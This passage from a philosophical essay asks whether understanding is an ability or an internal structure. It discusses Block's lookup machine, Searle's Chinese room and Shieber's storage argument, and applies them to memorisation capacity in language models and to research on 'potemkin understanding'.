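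Block also used Martians to show that he did not think intelligence required a human brain. Suppose we trade with the Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. It would be crude prejudice to conclude that they had never been intelligent. Dummett had written that a Martian or a robot that behaved in the essential ways would have as good a claim as any human to implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block thinks there is some truth in this, since many kinds of mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour, and he insists only that at least one kind could not.

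### Defending the ability theory

One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since even an hour of conversation would require more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that a merely possible counterexample is enough, because the theory is meant to define intelligence. If somebody defined a bachelor as a man who eats alone, we could refute the definition by imagining a bachelor who eats with friends, without having to find one. Block argues that the counterexample also works if the theory is a law of psychology, because the obstacles to building the machine come from physics, such as limits on how much information a piece of matter can store. The machine could exist in a world without those limits where people's psychology was just like ours.

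This answer works against the theory as an account of what understanding is, but not against the weaker claim that, in the actual world, only things that understand can keep up a sensible conversation on any topic. Nobody will ever encounter such a machine, so it isn't a counterexample to that claim.

Another reply is that Block's remark that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers would apply to any machine that people design. Block disagrees. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us. But if the string-searching machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against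 the other, so they are in effect playing each other, and his brilliant moves are no evidence of his own skill.

The machine's fault is that its processing is too simple, whoever or whatever supplied the entries. These examples could suggest instead that its only fault is borrowing its answers, and a defender of the ability theory could then require that, for an ability to count, nobody else did the thinking. But Block says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tapes had come about by a cosmic accident, in which case there would be nobody to borrow from.

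A defender can also strengthen the criterion. The programmers have to know in advance how long the test will last, so perhaps we should require the ability to carry on for any length of time. Block points out that people can't do this either, because they die. The defender may reply that people could carry on indefinitely if we ignored death, boredom and the limits of memory, whereas the machine would still run out of tape. Block agrees that this is probably true. But to say it, we have to separate a person's way of handling language from her memory and motivation, which means talking about internal mechanisms. Podlaskowski faced the same difficulty when he tried to set aside the limits on Mara's memory for sums.

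Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block's machine faces such an explosion because each extra exchange multiplies the number of conversations it has to store. Dennett therefore suggested that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies without such an explosion.

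Block replies that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its replies. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not. And a computer that worked out the path of every particle in your body could in principle predict everything you would type, without any explosion, by solving the same equations again and again. Block suspects that this computer would be doing physics while you were doing philosophy, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. This is the least convincing of his examples, because a simulation that detailed would copy the organisation of your brain, and that organisation may matter.

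Block's machine would pass a test that separated Lisa, who had a list of sentences, from Wanda, who had a state for each word. In this test, we teach the machine a new word and see whether it can use the word in other sentences. If the lesson is part of the hour's conversation, the programmers have already allowed for it. The interrogator may type "Let's call a dog with one ear a blick. Could a blick be under the table?", and there will be a tape on which the next sentence is sensible. Lisa fails because her list covers only sentences, while the machine's list also covers lessons. To make the machine fail, we would have to damage or change its entries, or make the test longer than its designers had planned.

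### Whether sharing parts is enough

A lack of shared parts among the entries may not explain why the machine fails to understand, because Block described a second version whose entries do share parts. In that version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree. Conversations that begin with the same remark use a single copy of it and separate only where they begin to differ.

A small example shows how much the conversations share. Suppose the interrogator can choose from only ten sentences, the conversation lasts for three exchanges, and the programmers provide one reply at each point. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible conversations of six sentences each, so a machine that stores them separately has to hold 6,000 sentences. The tree needs 10 remarks for the first exchange, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, plus a reply to each, which makes 2,220 sentences.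 Deleting the reply to one of the opening remarks would spoil 100 conversations.

If a shared mechanism is defined as a standing part that contributes to more than one response, the tree has many. Yet Block says it is no more intelligent than the first version, and this seems right. The conversations share parts because they start the same way, which has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. In the miniature tree, each of the interrogator's ten sentences has 111 separate entries, one for every point at which she might type it. No part of the machine deals specifically with dogs, so if people began to use "dog" to mean cat, the programmers would have to rewrite every entry containing the word.

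So sharing parts is not enough. The critic of the ability theory must also require that the shared parts correspond to words and grammar, and Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives a reason to doubt whether even that would be enough.

Searle, an American philosopher, was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people will answer that he did not, and so would the program. The program inferred this from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. It could use the same information for any number of restaurant stories, so it was not a list of stories and answers.

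Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the shapes in one batch with those in another and for handing certain shapes back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

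Searle says that his argument applies to "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer". By "formal" he means that the principles identify symbols only by their shapes. The rule book could therefore have a separate rule for each word and others for combining words, as in the 21-axiom theory. If a rule tied the shape "a" to some further shape, the man would use it for all ten sentences containing "a", and changing the rule would change his answers to all ten. He would do well on Evans's and Davies's tests without knowing that "a" refers to John.

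The most common answer, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols does. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply may say that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the question under discussion. He adds that one could also describe a stomach as processing information, though nobody thinks a stomach understands anything.

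Searle is right that his critics need a better reason than the quality of the answers. But the man's failure to understand doesn't show that nothing in him, or made up partly of him, understands. If we gave the adding machine's table of 200 rows, with instructions for using it, to someone who had never seen a numeral, he would produce correct sums without knowing that they were sums. His ignorance would be irrelevant to whether anything in the room was adding. Searle, who says that his own adding machine understands nothing, certainly thinks understanding is different from adding, and he may well be right, but he has to explain the difference.

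The original room also fits the dispositional theory poorly. It deals only in writing, so it lacks most of the dispositions that Mara has when she understands her brother. It can't pick out a drawing of a hamburger or notice that one is burned. Some of Searle's critics therefore proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that we could put him inside the robot too. Some of the squiggles would now come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before. The systems reply also applies here, and it is stronger because the connections to the camera and legs, which are outside the man, now tie the symbols to actual hamburgers.

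The hardest case for Searle is a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story. He imagines the man working an enormous set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for one in her brain. If he turns the right taps, a correct answer comes out. Every part of her brain that she uses for more than one sentence has a counterpart in the pipes, and the counterparts affect each other in the same pattern. Searle says that there is still no understanding, because the pipes copy only the form of what the brain does and not its causal powers. He allows that Martians made of something else might also have these powers, and compares this with whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But we can test for photosynthesis by checking for what it produces, whereas Searle describes no way to test whether the Martians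 have the right causal powers without already knowing whether they understand.

### Harvey, who translates into thought

Shared parts may be necessary for understanding even if they are not enough for it. A possible counterexample is Harvey, a character the American philosopher Stephen Schiffer invented in 1987. Harvey is supposed to understand a language although nothing in him amounts to a compositional theory of what its sentences mean.

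Pagin and Westerståhl's *Compositionality II* describes how Harvey works. Carmen says "Some snow is white" to Harvey, and he comes to believe that she said that some snow is white. Schiffer assumes that Harvey thinks in an inner language with its own words and grammar. When Harvey hears Carmen, an inner sentence about the words she uttered goes into his "belief box", meaning that he believes it. A mechanism then produces a second inner sentence, about what she said. This mechanism works only on the forms of inner sentences, much as a person could convert a text into Morse code without being able to read it. The mechanism never uses the information that "snow" refers to snow.

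Balcarras (2023), in *Is meaning cognized?*, defends a similar account of how we know what sentences mean. When John hears "Goats eat cans", a mechanism finds the matching sentence in his language of thought and puts it in the blank in an inner version of "'Goats eat cans' means that ____". This gives him a true belief about what the sentence means. A German could tell other Germans something useful by expressing the same belief in German, even though it may look trivial when written in English. Balcarras concludes that we can explain how John understands the sentence without assuming that he tacitly knows a theory of meaning.

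Harvey's mechanism has structure, so he does not show that understanding can do without it, although he is sometimes taken to. The mechanism has to cope with sentences he has never heard, and both Schiffer and Balcarras make the translation recursive, so that it reuses a limited set of steps. An entry that links "goats" to an inner word will help him with every sentence about goats, and if an injury removed it, he would lose all those sentences together. Harvey's sentences therefore share mechanisms, even though he has no set of states that describe what words refer to.

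He may not even lack those. Suppose he has a state that leads from the name "a" to his inner name for John. This state contributes to his understanding of all ten sentences containing "a", and if it led instead to his inner name for Harry, he would take all ten to be about Harry. Evans and Davies required the same of Wanda. Balcarras can say that the state merely links one symbol to another, but a follower of Evans can reply that tacit knowledge was never more than a state with this sort of role.

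Pagin and Westerståhl object instead that Harvey's translation only matches inner sentences with other inner sentences, which doesn't by itself explain how he gets Carmen's meaning right. A full explanation must also cover how spoken sentences lead to inner ones, and how inner ones relate to facts about snow. If *g* is the step from spoken to inner sentences, *f* is Harvey's translation, and *h* is the step from inner sentences to facts, then *h*(*f*(*g*(*s*))) gives the meaning of any spoken sentence *s*. A theorist who spells out all three has given a systematic theory of meaning after all. Balcarras can accept this, because he claims only that the hearer doesn't need to know the theory. Schiffer would resist any suggestion that the theory must be compositional. In *Expression-Meaning and Vagueness*, he argues from the vagueness of ordinary words that no spoken language has a compositional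 theory of meaning, so we have to explain understanding in some other way.

Like the man in Searle's room, Harvey matches symbols with symbols by their shapes. We are inclined to say that Harvey understands, because the symbols he ends up with are his own thoughts, and he already knows about snow and can be surprised by it. The man in the room ends up with more symbols that mean nothing to him. If this is what makes the difference, how someone gets from a sentence to a thought may matter less than whether she gets to one.

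The example of signal flags supports the same conclusion. Sailors raise one flag to say they need medical assistance and another to say they have a pilot on board. A sailor who has memorised what these flags mean has a sentence-by-sentence store, with no shared parts that correspond to words, but she still understands the flags. When she sees the medical flag, she will conclude that somebody is ill and look for a doctor. Lisa similarly has a separate entry for "Fa", from which she learns that John is bald. She can combine this with whatever else she knows about John, whereas Block's machine gets only another sentence to type.

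### Thoughts that come in families

If understanding a sentence means arriving at a thought, we can ask whether thoughts need shared parts even when flags do not. Evans believed that they do, in a sense. Under his generality constraint, roughly, a person who can think that John is bald must also be able to think that John is happy, provided she has the idea of being happy. She must also be able to think that Harry is bald if she can think about Harry. On this view, thinking that John is bald means using two abilities together, one for thinking about John and one for thinking of things as bald, and she can use each of them in other thoughts. Evans's claim was about what it is to have a thought, and it did not depend on findings about the brain.

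The sailor meets this condition. If she can think that the other crew needs a doctor, she can also think that her own crew needs one, or that the other crew needs a pilot, even if there is no flag for either message. A parrot that squawks "Man overboard!" whenever it hears a splash probably can't do this.

Block's machine is harder to classify. It answers sensibly when asked whether John is bald, whether Harry is bald and whether either is happy, so it satisfies the generality constraint if the constraint requires only this pattern of behaviour. It fails if the constraint requires a single ability to be used in all the answers about John, because each answer comes from a separate entry. Evans's talk of abilities suggests this second reading. But a defender of the ability theory can't use that reading to exclude the machine without admitting that the causes of the behaviour matter, which is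 what Block wanted to prove.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor started from a similar pattern but treated it as something to explain. People who understand "Ann loves Bob" also understand "Bob loves Ann". Fodor called this systematicity and argued that the best explanation is that people work out both sentences from the same words and the same construction. He and Zenon Pylyshyn also applied the argument to thought, using it against theories that treat the mind as a connectionist network with no sentence-like structure. They argued that such a network could just as easily have one of the two thoughts without the other. Someone like Lisa could also have learned one sentence without the other, so if everybody had a list, it would be a remarkable coincidence that nobody's list contained only one of the pair.

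Pagin and Westerståhl find the argument weaker than it looks. When we can't make sense of a combination of words, we conclude that it has no meaning rather than that we have failed to understand it. Perhaps Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is an example. If we treat every exception this way, people will count as perfectly systematic whatever happens. That is a good reason not to rely much on strange sentences, but it doesn't affect ordinary ones. Everyone agrees that "Bob loves Ann" has a meaning, so a speaker who understood "Ann loves Bob" but not "Bob loves Ann" would be a real exception, and such speakers are at least very hard to find.

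Systematicity is therefore good evidence that human speakers have shared mechanisms, but it does not show that anything that understands must have them. The generality constraint would come closer to showing that, if it is true and read in the stronger sense. Even then, it would constrain a speaker's thoughts, not how she gets to them from words.

### What each view costs

Someone impressed by Dummett's Martian could hold that understanding is just the ability. She can say that Chomsky's patient had an ability he couldn't exercise. But she must accept that Block's machine, which only searches a tape, would understand English if it existed. That is a lot to accept, even if, as she might reply, the machine is so unlike anything we will ever meet that our instincts about it are worth little. She can also point out that Block himself is unsure what he would say if human beings turned out to work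 in the same way.

The opposite view is that understanding is the structure, and the ability is only its usual effect. This view easily accounts for the patient. But it also implies that something could understand English even if nothing it would do, in any circumstances, showed that it did, which is hard to believe. It is also hard to specify the right structure without excluding the Martians. If we accept any structure that would produce suitable responses, we are again defining understanding by the ability, and Block's tapes would count as understanding.

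Searle's view avoids this by also requiring the right causal powers. But then neither a speaker's behaviour nor a complete account of how her internal parts are organised would settle whether she understands, and Searle has not said what else to look for.

Heck, in *Reason and Language*, looks for what is missing at the level of the person. A man who tells his wife that he loves her does so for a reason, unlike when he coughs. Heck therefore argues that competence is, roughly, conscious knowledge of what utterances mean, and not just the ability to use a language. Suppose a professor writes a letter of recommendation that says only that a student is punctual and has excellent penmanship. Readers learn what he thinks of the student by asking why he chose to say only that. If Block's machine typed the same letter, there would be no point in asking why the machine had chosen those words, though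 we might ask why the programmers had. This view fits adult conversation well, but it is more demanding than the other views and hard to apply to a toddler, who follows many remarks but may not explicitly know what any of them means.

A compromise is to say that understanding is an ability that has to come about in a suitable way. This is close to what Block's argument supports, and it gives a sensible answer about the patient, the Martians, the sailor and the machine. Its weakness is that "suitable" is vague. Block says only that the processing must have a certain "richness", perhaps to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He compares himself to somebody who can tell that paper clips are not alive without having a theory of life. One way to be more specific is to use the generality constraint, which would require abilities that a thinker can reuse in other thoughts.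 Searle would still object, because he could put a rule book with that structure in his room.

The compromise also means that suitable responses can never guarantee understanding, because a tape might be producing them. With people this makes almost no practical difference, since a teacher who questions her pupil can be quite sure that he has not memorised every conversation they might have.

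## What output can show about internal structure

When a pupil answers well, his teacher accepts that he has understood because nothing else explains his answers nearly as well. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It can go wrong, since the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be false. Its strength depends on the rival explanations.

There are more possible explanations for a machine's good answers than for a pupil's. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes a dispute from the 1970s. James Moor argued that passing the Turing test would be good evidence that a machine could think. Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation was that the machine was following a particular computational procedure. Moor answered that his own explanation was at least as good. Shieber doubts that anyone can compare "it is intelligent" with "it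 is looking up the replies in a table" without assuming what they want to prove. A rule for comparing explanations would help, as would an independent reason to reject the table.

### The simplest account that fits

Bennett proposed in 1973 that observers should credit a creature with nothing richer than its behaviour requires. He imagined observers studying a tribe of ape-like creatures that might have a language, and asked when they could credit the creatures with beliefs and intentions. If a creature always makes the same movement in response to the same stimulus, the observers have no reason to mention beliefs.

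Suppose one of the creatures roars at a visitor. It may intend to frighten him, or only to make him run away, which is a simpler intention because it involves no view about what is going on in his mind. Bennett calls this sort of simpler rival a "challenge from below". To test it, the observers can ask how the creature would act if the visitor obviously couldn't run. If it would still roar, that is evidence against the simpler account. Another simple account may then replace it, such as that the creature roars at anything large, and the observers have to vary the situation again. Bennett accepts that if no variation would ever rule out the simpler rivals, we are not entitled to the richer account.

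Bennett thought that quite rich accounts could survive this. In his main example, one tribesman acts out a man being hit on the head, and another steps out from under a palm tree just before a coconut falls. Bennett argues in small steps for a seemingly extravagant conclusion, that the second man took the first to be warning him about the coconut. The performance obviously won't fell a tree or catch a fish, so its target must be the man watching it. It affects him only through what he sees, so the performer probably wants him to believe something. The belief is presumably about somebody being hit on the head, and the only such belief worth giving him at that moment is that he is in danger. At each step, the observers need to know enough about the tribe to reject the alternatives.

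Bennett was writing about behaviour without language, but his method also works for sentences. Suppose we say "The dog is under the table" to a listener we don't know, who then looks under the table. We can explain this in several ways that are simpler than saying the listener understood us, and each explanation calls for a different test.

| Simpler account | A test that would count against it |
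|---|---|
| The listener looks under the table whenever it hears "table" | Say "The dog is on the table" |
| It has learned the whole sentence as a signal | Say "The parrot is under the ironing board" |
| It responds to the words but ignores their order | Say "The table is under the dog" |
| It follows the speaker's eyes | Say the sentence from another room |

Repeating the original sentence a thousand times would remove none of these rivals, so the variety of the tests matters more than their number. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *Understanding Is a Process* that no single test of a machine is sufficient, because the machine can pass one test and then fail a slightly different version of it. For example, adding a tiny amount of noise to a picture can make an image classifier put it in a different category. They also recommend looking closely at failures, as a teacher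 does when she asks a pupil to show how he reached a wrong answer.

Tests of this kind can't rule out one rival explanation, a sentence-by-sentence list like Lisa's, because a critic can add an entry for each new sentence we try. The list even looks like a strong candidate by Bennett's rule, since each entry is just a stimulus and a response. To rule it out, we have to show that it would be too big.

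### How long a conversation a list could cover

Shieber accepts that Block's machine, which looks up whole conversations on a tape, is logically possible. He argues that a fairly short test could still show that a real machine does not work that way.

Shieber begins with sampling. If we throw darts at random at a board and three-quarters of them land in the red part, we can conclude that a good deal of the board is red, including places no dart has hit. Similarly, a machine that would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations is unlikely to do so in at least three-quarters of a large random sample. Shieber calculates that for *k* conversations, the chance of this is at most e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and less than 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

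So a modest number of tests can be good evidence about an enormous number of conversations that nobody has tried. A machine that relied on a list would need entries for a large share of them, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Shieber compares this with the most that anything could store:

1. Physics suggests that the smallest region that could hold one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A cubic metre could then hold 10¹⁰⁵ bits.
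2. The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. To be safe, he raises this to 10²⁰⁰.
3. English text carries about one bit per character, which means roughly that each extra character doubles the number of plausible texts. After about 670 characters, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ of them.

Those 670 characters come to about 140 words, which a person can say in less than a minute. The result does not depend much on how many bits the universe can hold. Even if it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would need only about 800 words. The shorter paper *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber 2006) uses a stricter estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits, which would reduce the length to about 80 words. According to the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a later version of the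 calculation gives a limit of a few seconds.

Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that all his tapes could fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber replies that current physics limits how much information any region of space can hold, however finely its matter divides. Block's machine could still exist in a world with different physics, but that possibility doesn't help explain a machine in ours.

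Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument against the Turing test, and says that some other argument might still show that a machine could pass it without intelligence. His calculation assumes that the tester chooses the conversations at random and keeps them secret from the machine. He points out that a demonstrator who sticks to topics his program handles well can produce a very impressive transcript. A reader learns almost nothing from it, because only the demonstrator knows how he picked the questions. The same problem arises if an exam for a language model uses questions that were in the model's training text.

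### Four books for adding numbers

A conversation is hard to analyse because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, therefore replaces Searle's Chinese room with a room for addition. The man inside doesn't know how to add. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to follow the instructions in a book to return the sums.

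Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The man uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and carries on until he reaches an entry, which he copies out. Levesque agrees with Searle that a man who did this would not be adding, even if he had memorised the book. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at only about 10¹⁰⁰. A partial copy with 10²⁰ entries would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

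Book B is a pamphlet of instructions for adding column by column, as the machine with the 200-row table did, using a ten-by-ten table and four short procedures. Levesque claims that someone who memorised it would really be adding, even if he had never heard of addition and didn't realise what he was doing. He concludes that Searle cannot simply assume there is a book that would let a man produce good Chinese without understanding the language, because there is no such book for sums, and conversation is much harder.

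Levesque describes two more books. Book D works like Book B but takes the columns two at a time, using a 100-by-100 table. Book C relies on a device that holds the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the man uses it to add the numbers on his list one after another. Levesque counts both as ways of adding, because the man breaks the problem into parts and could easily handle a longer list. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the man looked up the answer in one step, Levesque would say that he did not know how to add.

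An observer outside the room can rule out Book A because of its size. Books B, C and D give exactly the same answers, so she can't work out which of them the man is using from correct sums, however many she sees. She could learn more from his mistakes. If the table in Book B gives the wrong answer for 7 + 5, the man will go wrong in every column where those digits meet. A wrong entry for 37 + 45 in Book D would show up only when those two pairs of digits meet. Evans's speakers differed in much the same way, losing sentences either in whole rows or one at a time.

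Levesque's step from sums to conversation is less secure. He admits that we can only speak vaguely about what a book for Chinese would contain. Unlike a sum, which is either right or wrong, a conversation leaves room for vague remarks, changes of subject and stock questions like those of Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program would soon fail Levesque's test, which requires a long conversation on any topic. But many other methods may be better than Weizenbaum's and still much cruder than what people do. The storage argument can't exclude them, because they need little storage.

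### How much a language model can store

The same reasoning applies to language models, but the limit is much lower than the size of the universe. A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, numbers that its makers adjust during training. The largest models have around a trillion parameters.

If a sentence has twenty word positions, and each position has ten acceptable ways to continue, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. Ten is a cautious figure, because Shannon's estimate of five bits per word, which Shieber uses, gives about thirty-two choices per position. We can also assume that a list needs only one bit for each sentence, enough to record a "yes" or a "no" but not a reply.

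Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained small models on strings of 64 symbols, each chosen at random from 2,048. Each symbol carries 11 bits of information, so each string contains 704 bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict the symbols better than chance only if it has stored something about that string. As the researchers used more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter.

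At that rate, a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. The list needs 10²⁰, about 28 million times as much. A list that filled the whole model would cover only one sentence in 28 million, so it would almost certainly fail on the first sentence a tester picked at random. It could cover all such sentences of twelve words but not of thirteen, and a model a thousand times larger would raise that limit to fifteen.

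The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with a trillion is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from an experiment with random labels. The list would be too large under any of these estimates. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits, and even at that limit the list would be six million times too large.

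The limit here is the size of the model, not the laws of physics. Levesque thought in 2009 that a device with 10²⁰ entries was at the very edge of what people could build, and 10²⁰ bits is 12.5 million terabytes. If a model can also search a database, we have to count the database's contents too. For this sort of reason, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in the review *Machine understanding*, urge researchers to say exactly which system their claims are about. A trained model alone is a different system from the same model with internet access, and a commercial product may send different questions to different models without telling the user.

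So a language model that handles new twenty-word sentences well does not have a separate entry for each. We don't yet know what it has instead. It might have a standing part for each word, as Wanda does, or it might have stored millions of short phrases and learned to join them. In Evans's language, every sentence was a name and a predicate. A million names and a million predicates would make 10¹² sentences, which at one bit each would fit into a trillion-parameter model. A model could therefore have a list like Lisa's for short phrases but not for long ones. It might also use sentence patterns with gaps to fill, or many narrow rules that each work for one kind of topic.

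The training of language models gives another reason to think that they use some of the same parts for different sentences. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have stored most of that text word for word. When the researchers trained their own models on ordinary text, the models stored individual passages until they were nearly full, then began to pick up patterns that many passages had in common. One theory, they say, is that a model that runs out of room has to share information between examples. If that is right, the lack of space that prevents models from storing each sentence separately also helps to explain why they share information instead. But the shared information need not correspond to words or grammar.

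They also found that a model can reproduce a passage without having stored it. When the training set was large enough, models completed passages they had never seen about as often as passages from their training. An exact quotation therefore does not prove that a model memorised the passage, just as a calculator can give the answer to a sum without having stored it.

Storage limits can't rule out memorisation on an exam with a fixed set of questions. A million question-and-answer pairs, at a thousand bits each, come to 10⁹ bits, less than 0.03 per cent of what a trillion-parameter model could hold. If the questions have been published, a model may have memorised them all.

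### Questions that are not on the list

Chen and colleagues use an example to show how misleading a score can be. Two systems predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations, and EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right on one test, while EQUATION gets 76 per cent because the formula ignores air resistance. An imaginary Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks the test is only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION understands better because of what is inside it.

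Chen and colleagues don't take sides between the two doctors, whose disagreement is much like the one between the ability view and the structure view. But Dr Decode can learn a lot from output if she chooses her questions well. Suppose the table covers whole numbers of seconds from one to five. If she asks about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry. A third system might average the entries for two and three seconds, which gives 31.9 metres. That is close enough to pass a careless test, so she should also ask about ten seconds, which has no later entry to average with.

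Tests of language can follow the same plan. A tester can combine familiar words in ways that are unlikely to have occurred in the training text, like "The dentist's parrot is under the ironing board". She can also reword a problem without changing the answer, or alter it so that the answer should change. A familiar trick question is whether a kilogram of feathers is lighter than a kilogram of lead. If she asks instead about two kilograms of feathers and one of lead, a system that has stored "they weigh the same" will give that answer, which is now wrong. Using both rewording and alteration is best, because a system that ignored small changes would do well on rewording and badly on alteration, while one that made mistakes after any change would do badly on both.

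### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when the researchers asked it for lines in that scheme, it produced lines that did not rhyme. When they asked whether its own words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

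The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers first asked each model to define each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then set three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** the model had to say whether something was a genuine example of the concept. The literary examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have stored the answers. For psychology, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
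- **Generation:** the model had to produce an example that met certain conditions, such as a game with a particular number of players in which only some have a dominant strategy. This is a test of new combinations, since the model has to fit a familiar concept to conditions it may not have seen together.
- **Editing:** the model had to change something so that it became, or stopped being, an example. It might, for instance, have to complete a haiku with a missing section.

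Mancoridis and colleagues counted mistakes only where the model had defined the concept correctly. For classification, they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1 instead of 0.5. The table shows the rate without the doubling, which is how often each model was wrong.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
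| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them. To find out whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea at all, they asked models to produce examples and non-examples and then, in a separate conversation, to say which were which. The models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4o about 32 per cent.

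In another experiment, the researchers gave models questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. When a model answered correctly, they had it write and answer five related questions, then mark its own answers. One model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but marked that answer as incorrect. Across the whole experiment, about 31 per cent of the marks were wrong.

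### Are exams for people valid for models?

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from these results that exams can test understanding with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A teacher can't ask about every possible haiku, but she doesn't need to. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will give a wrong definition, and all his examples will be wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose him.

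More exactly, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant string of text into valid and invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can get all right only if their interpretation is *f\**. A correct definition is often a keystone for people. But a model might have an interpretation that no human would have, which agrees with *f\** on the keystone and disagrees elsewhere. Passing the test would then show that a person understood the concept, but not that the model did.

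A teacher already knows enough about pupils to rule out most of the simpler explanations that Bennett would want her to consider. She doesn't have the same knowledge about a language model, so the same answers can be strong evidence about a pupil but weak evidence about a model.

The paper's summary goes further, claiming that exams for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. That is too strong, because the formal result shows that matching misunderstandings are sufficient for an exam to be valid, not that they are necessary. An exam could also be valid for a model with very strange misunderstandings, as long as its questions happened to expose them. A tester needs to know whether any interpretation the model might have would pass the exam and still be wrong.

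The comparison to people has a more serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that their tasks might be too hard for people as well, and they answer it with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. The rhyming example is convincing, since someone who can explain the scheme and can hear that two words don't rhyme would normally choose different words. But a few examples don't show how often people fail at these tasks. Plenty of people can say what a Shakespearean sonnet is but couldn't write one, and Ryle's foreign scholar had much the same trouble with English grammar. Two sensible people might also disagree about whether a stranger on Reddit is committing the sunk cost fallacy. To show that the gap between defining a concept and using it is specific to models, the researchers would need to give people the same tasks and compare the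 error rates.

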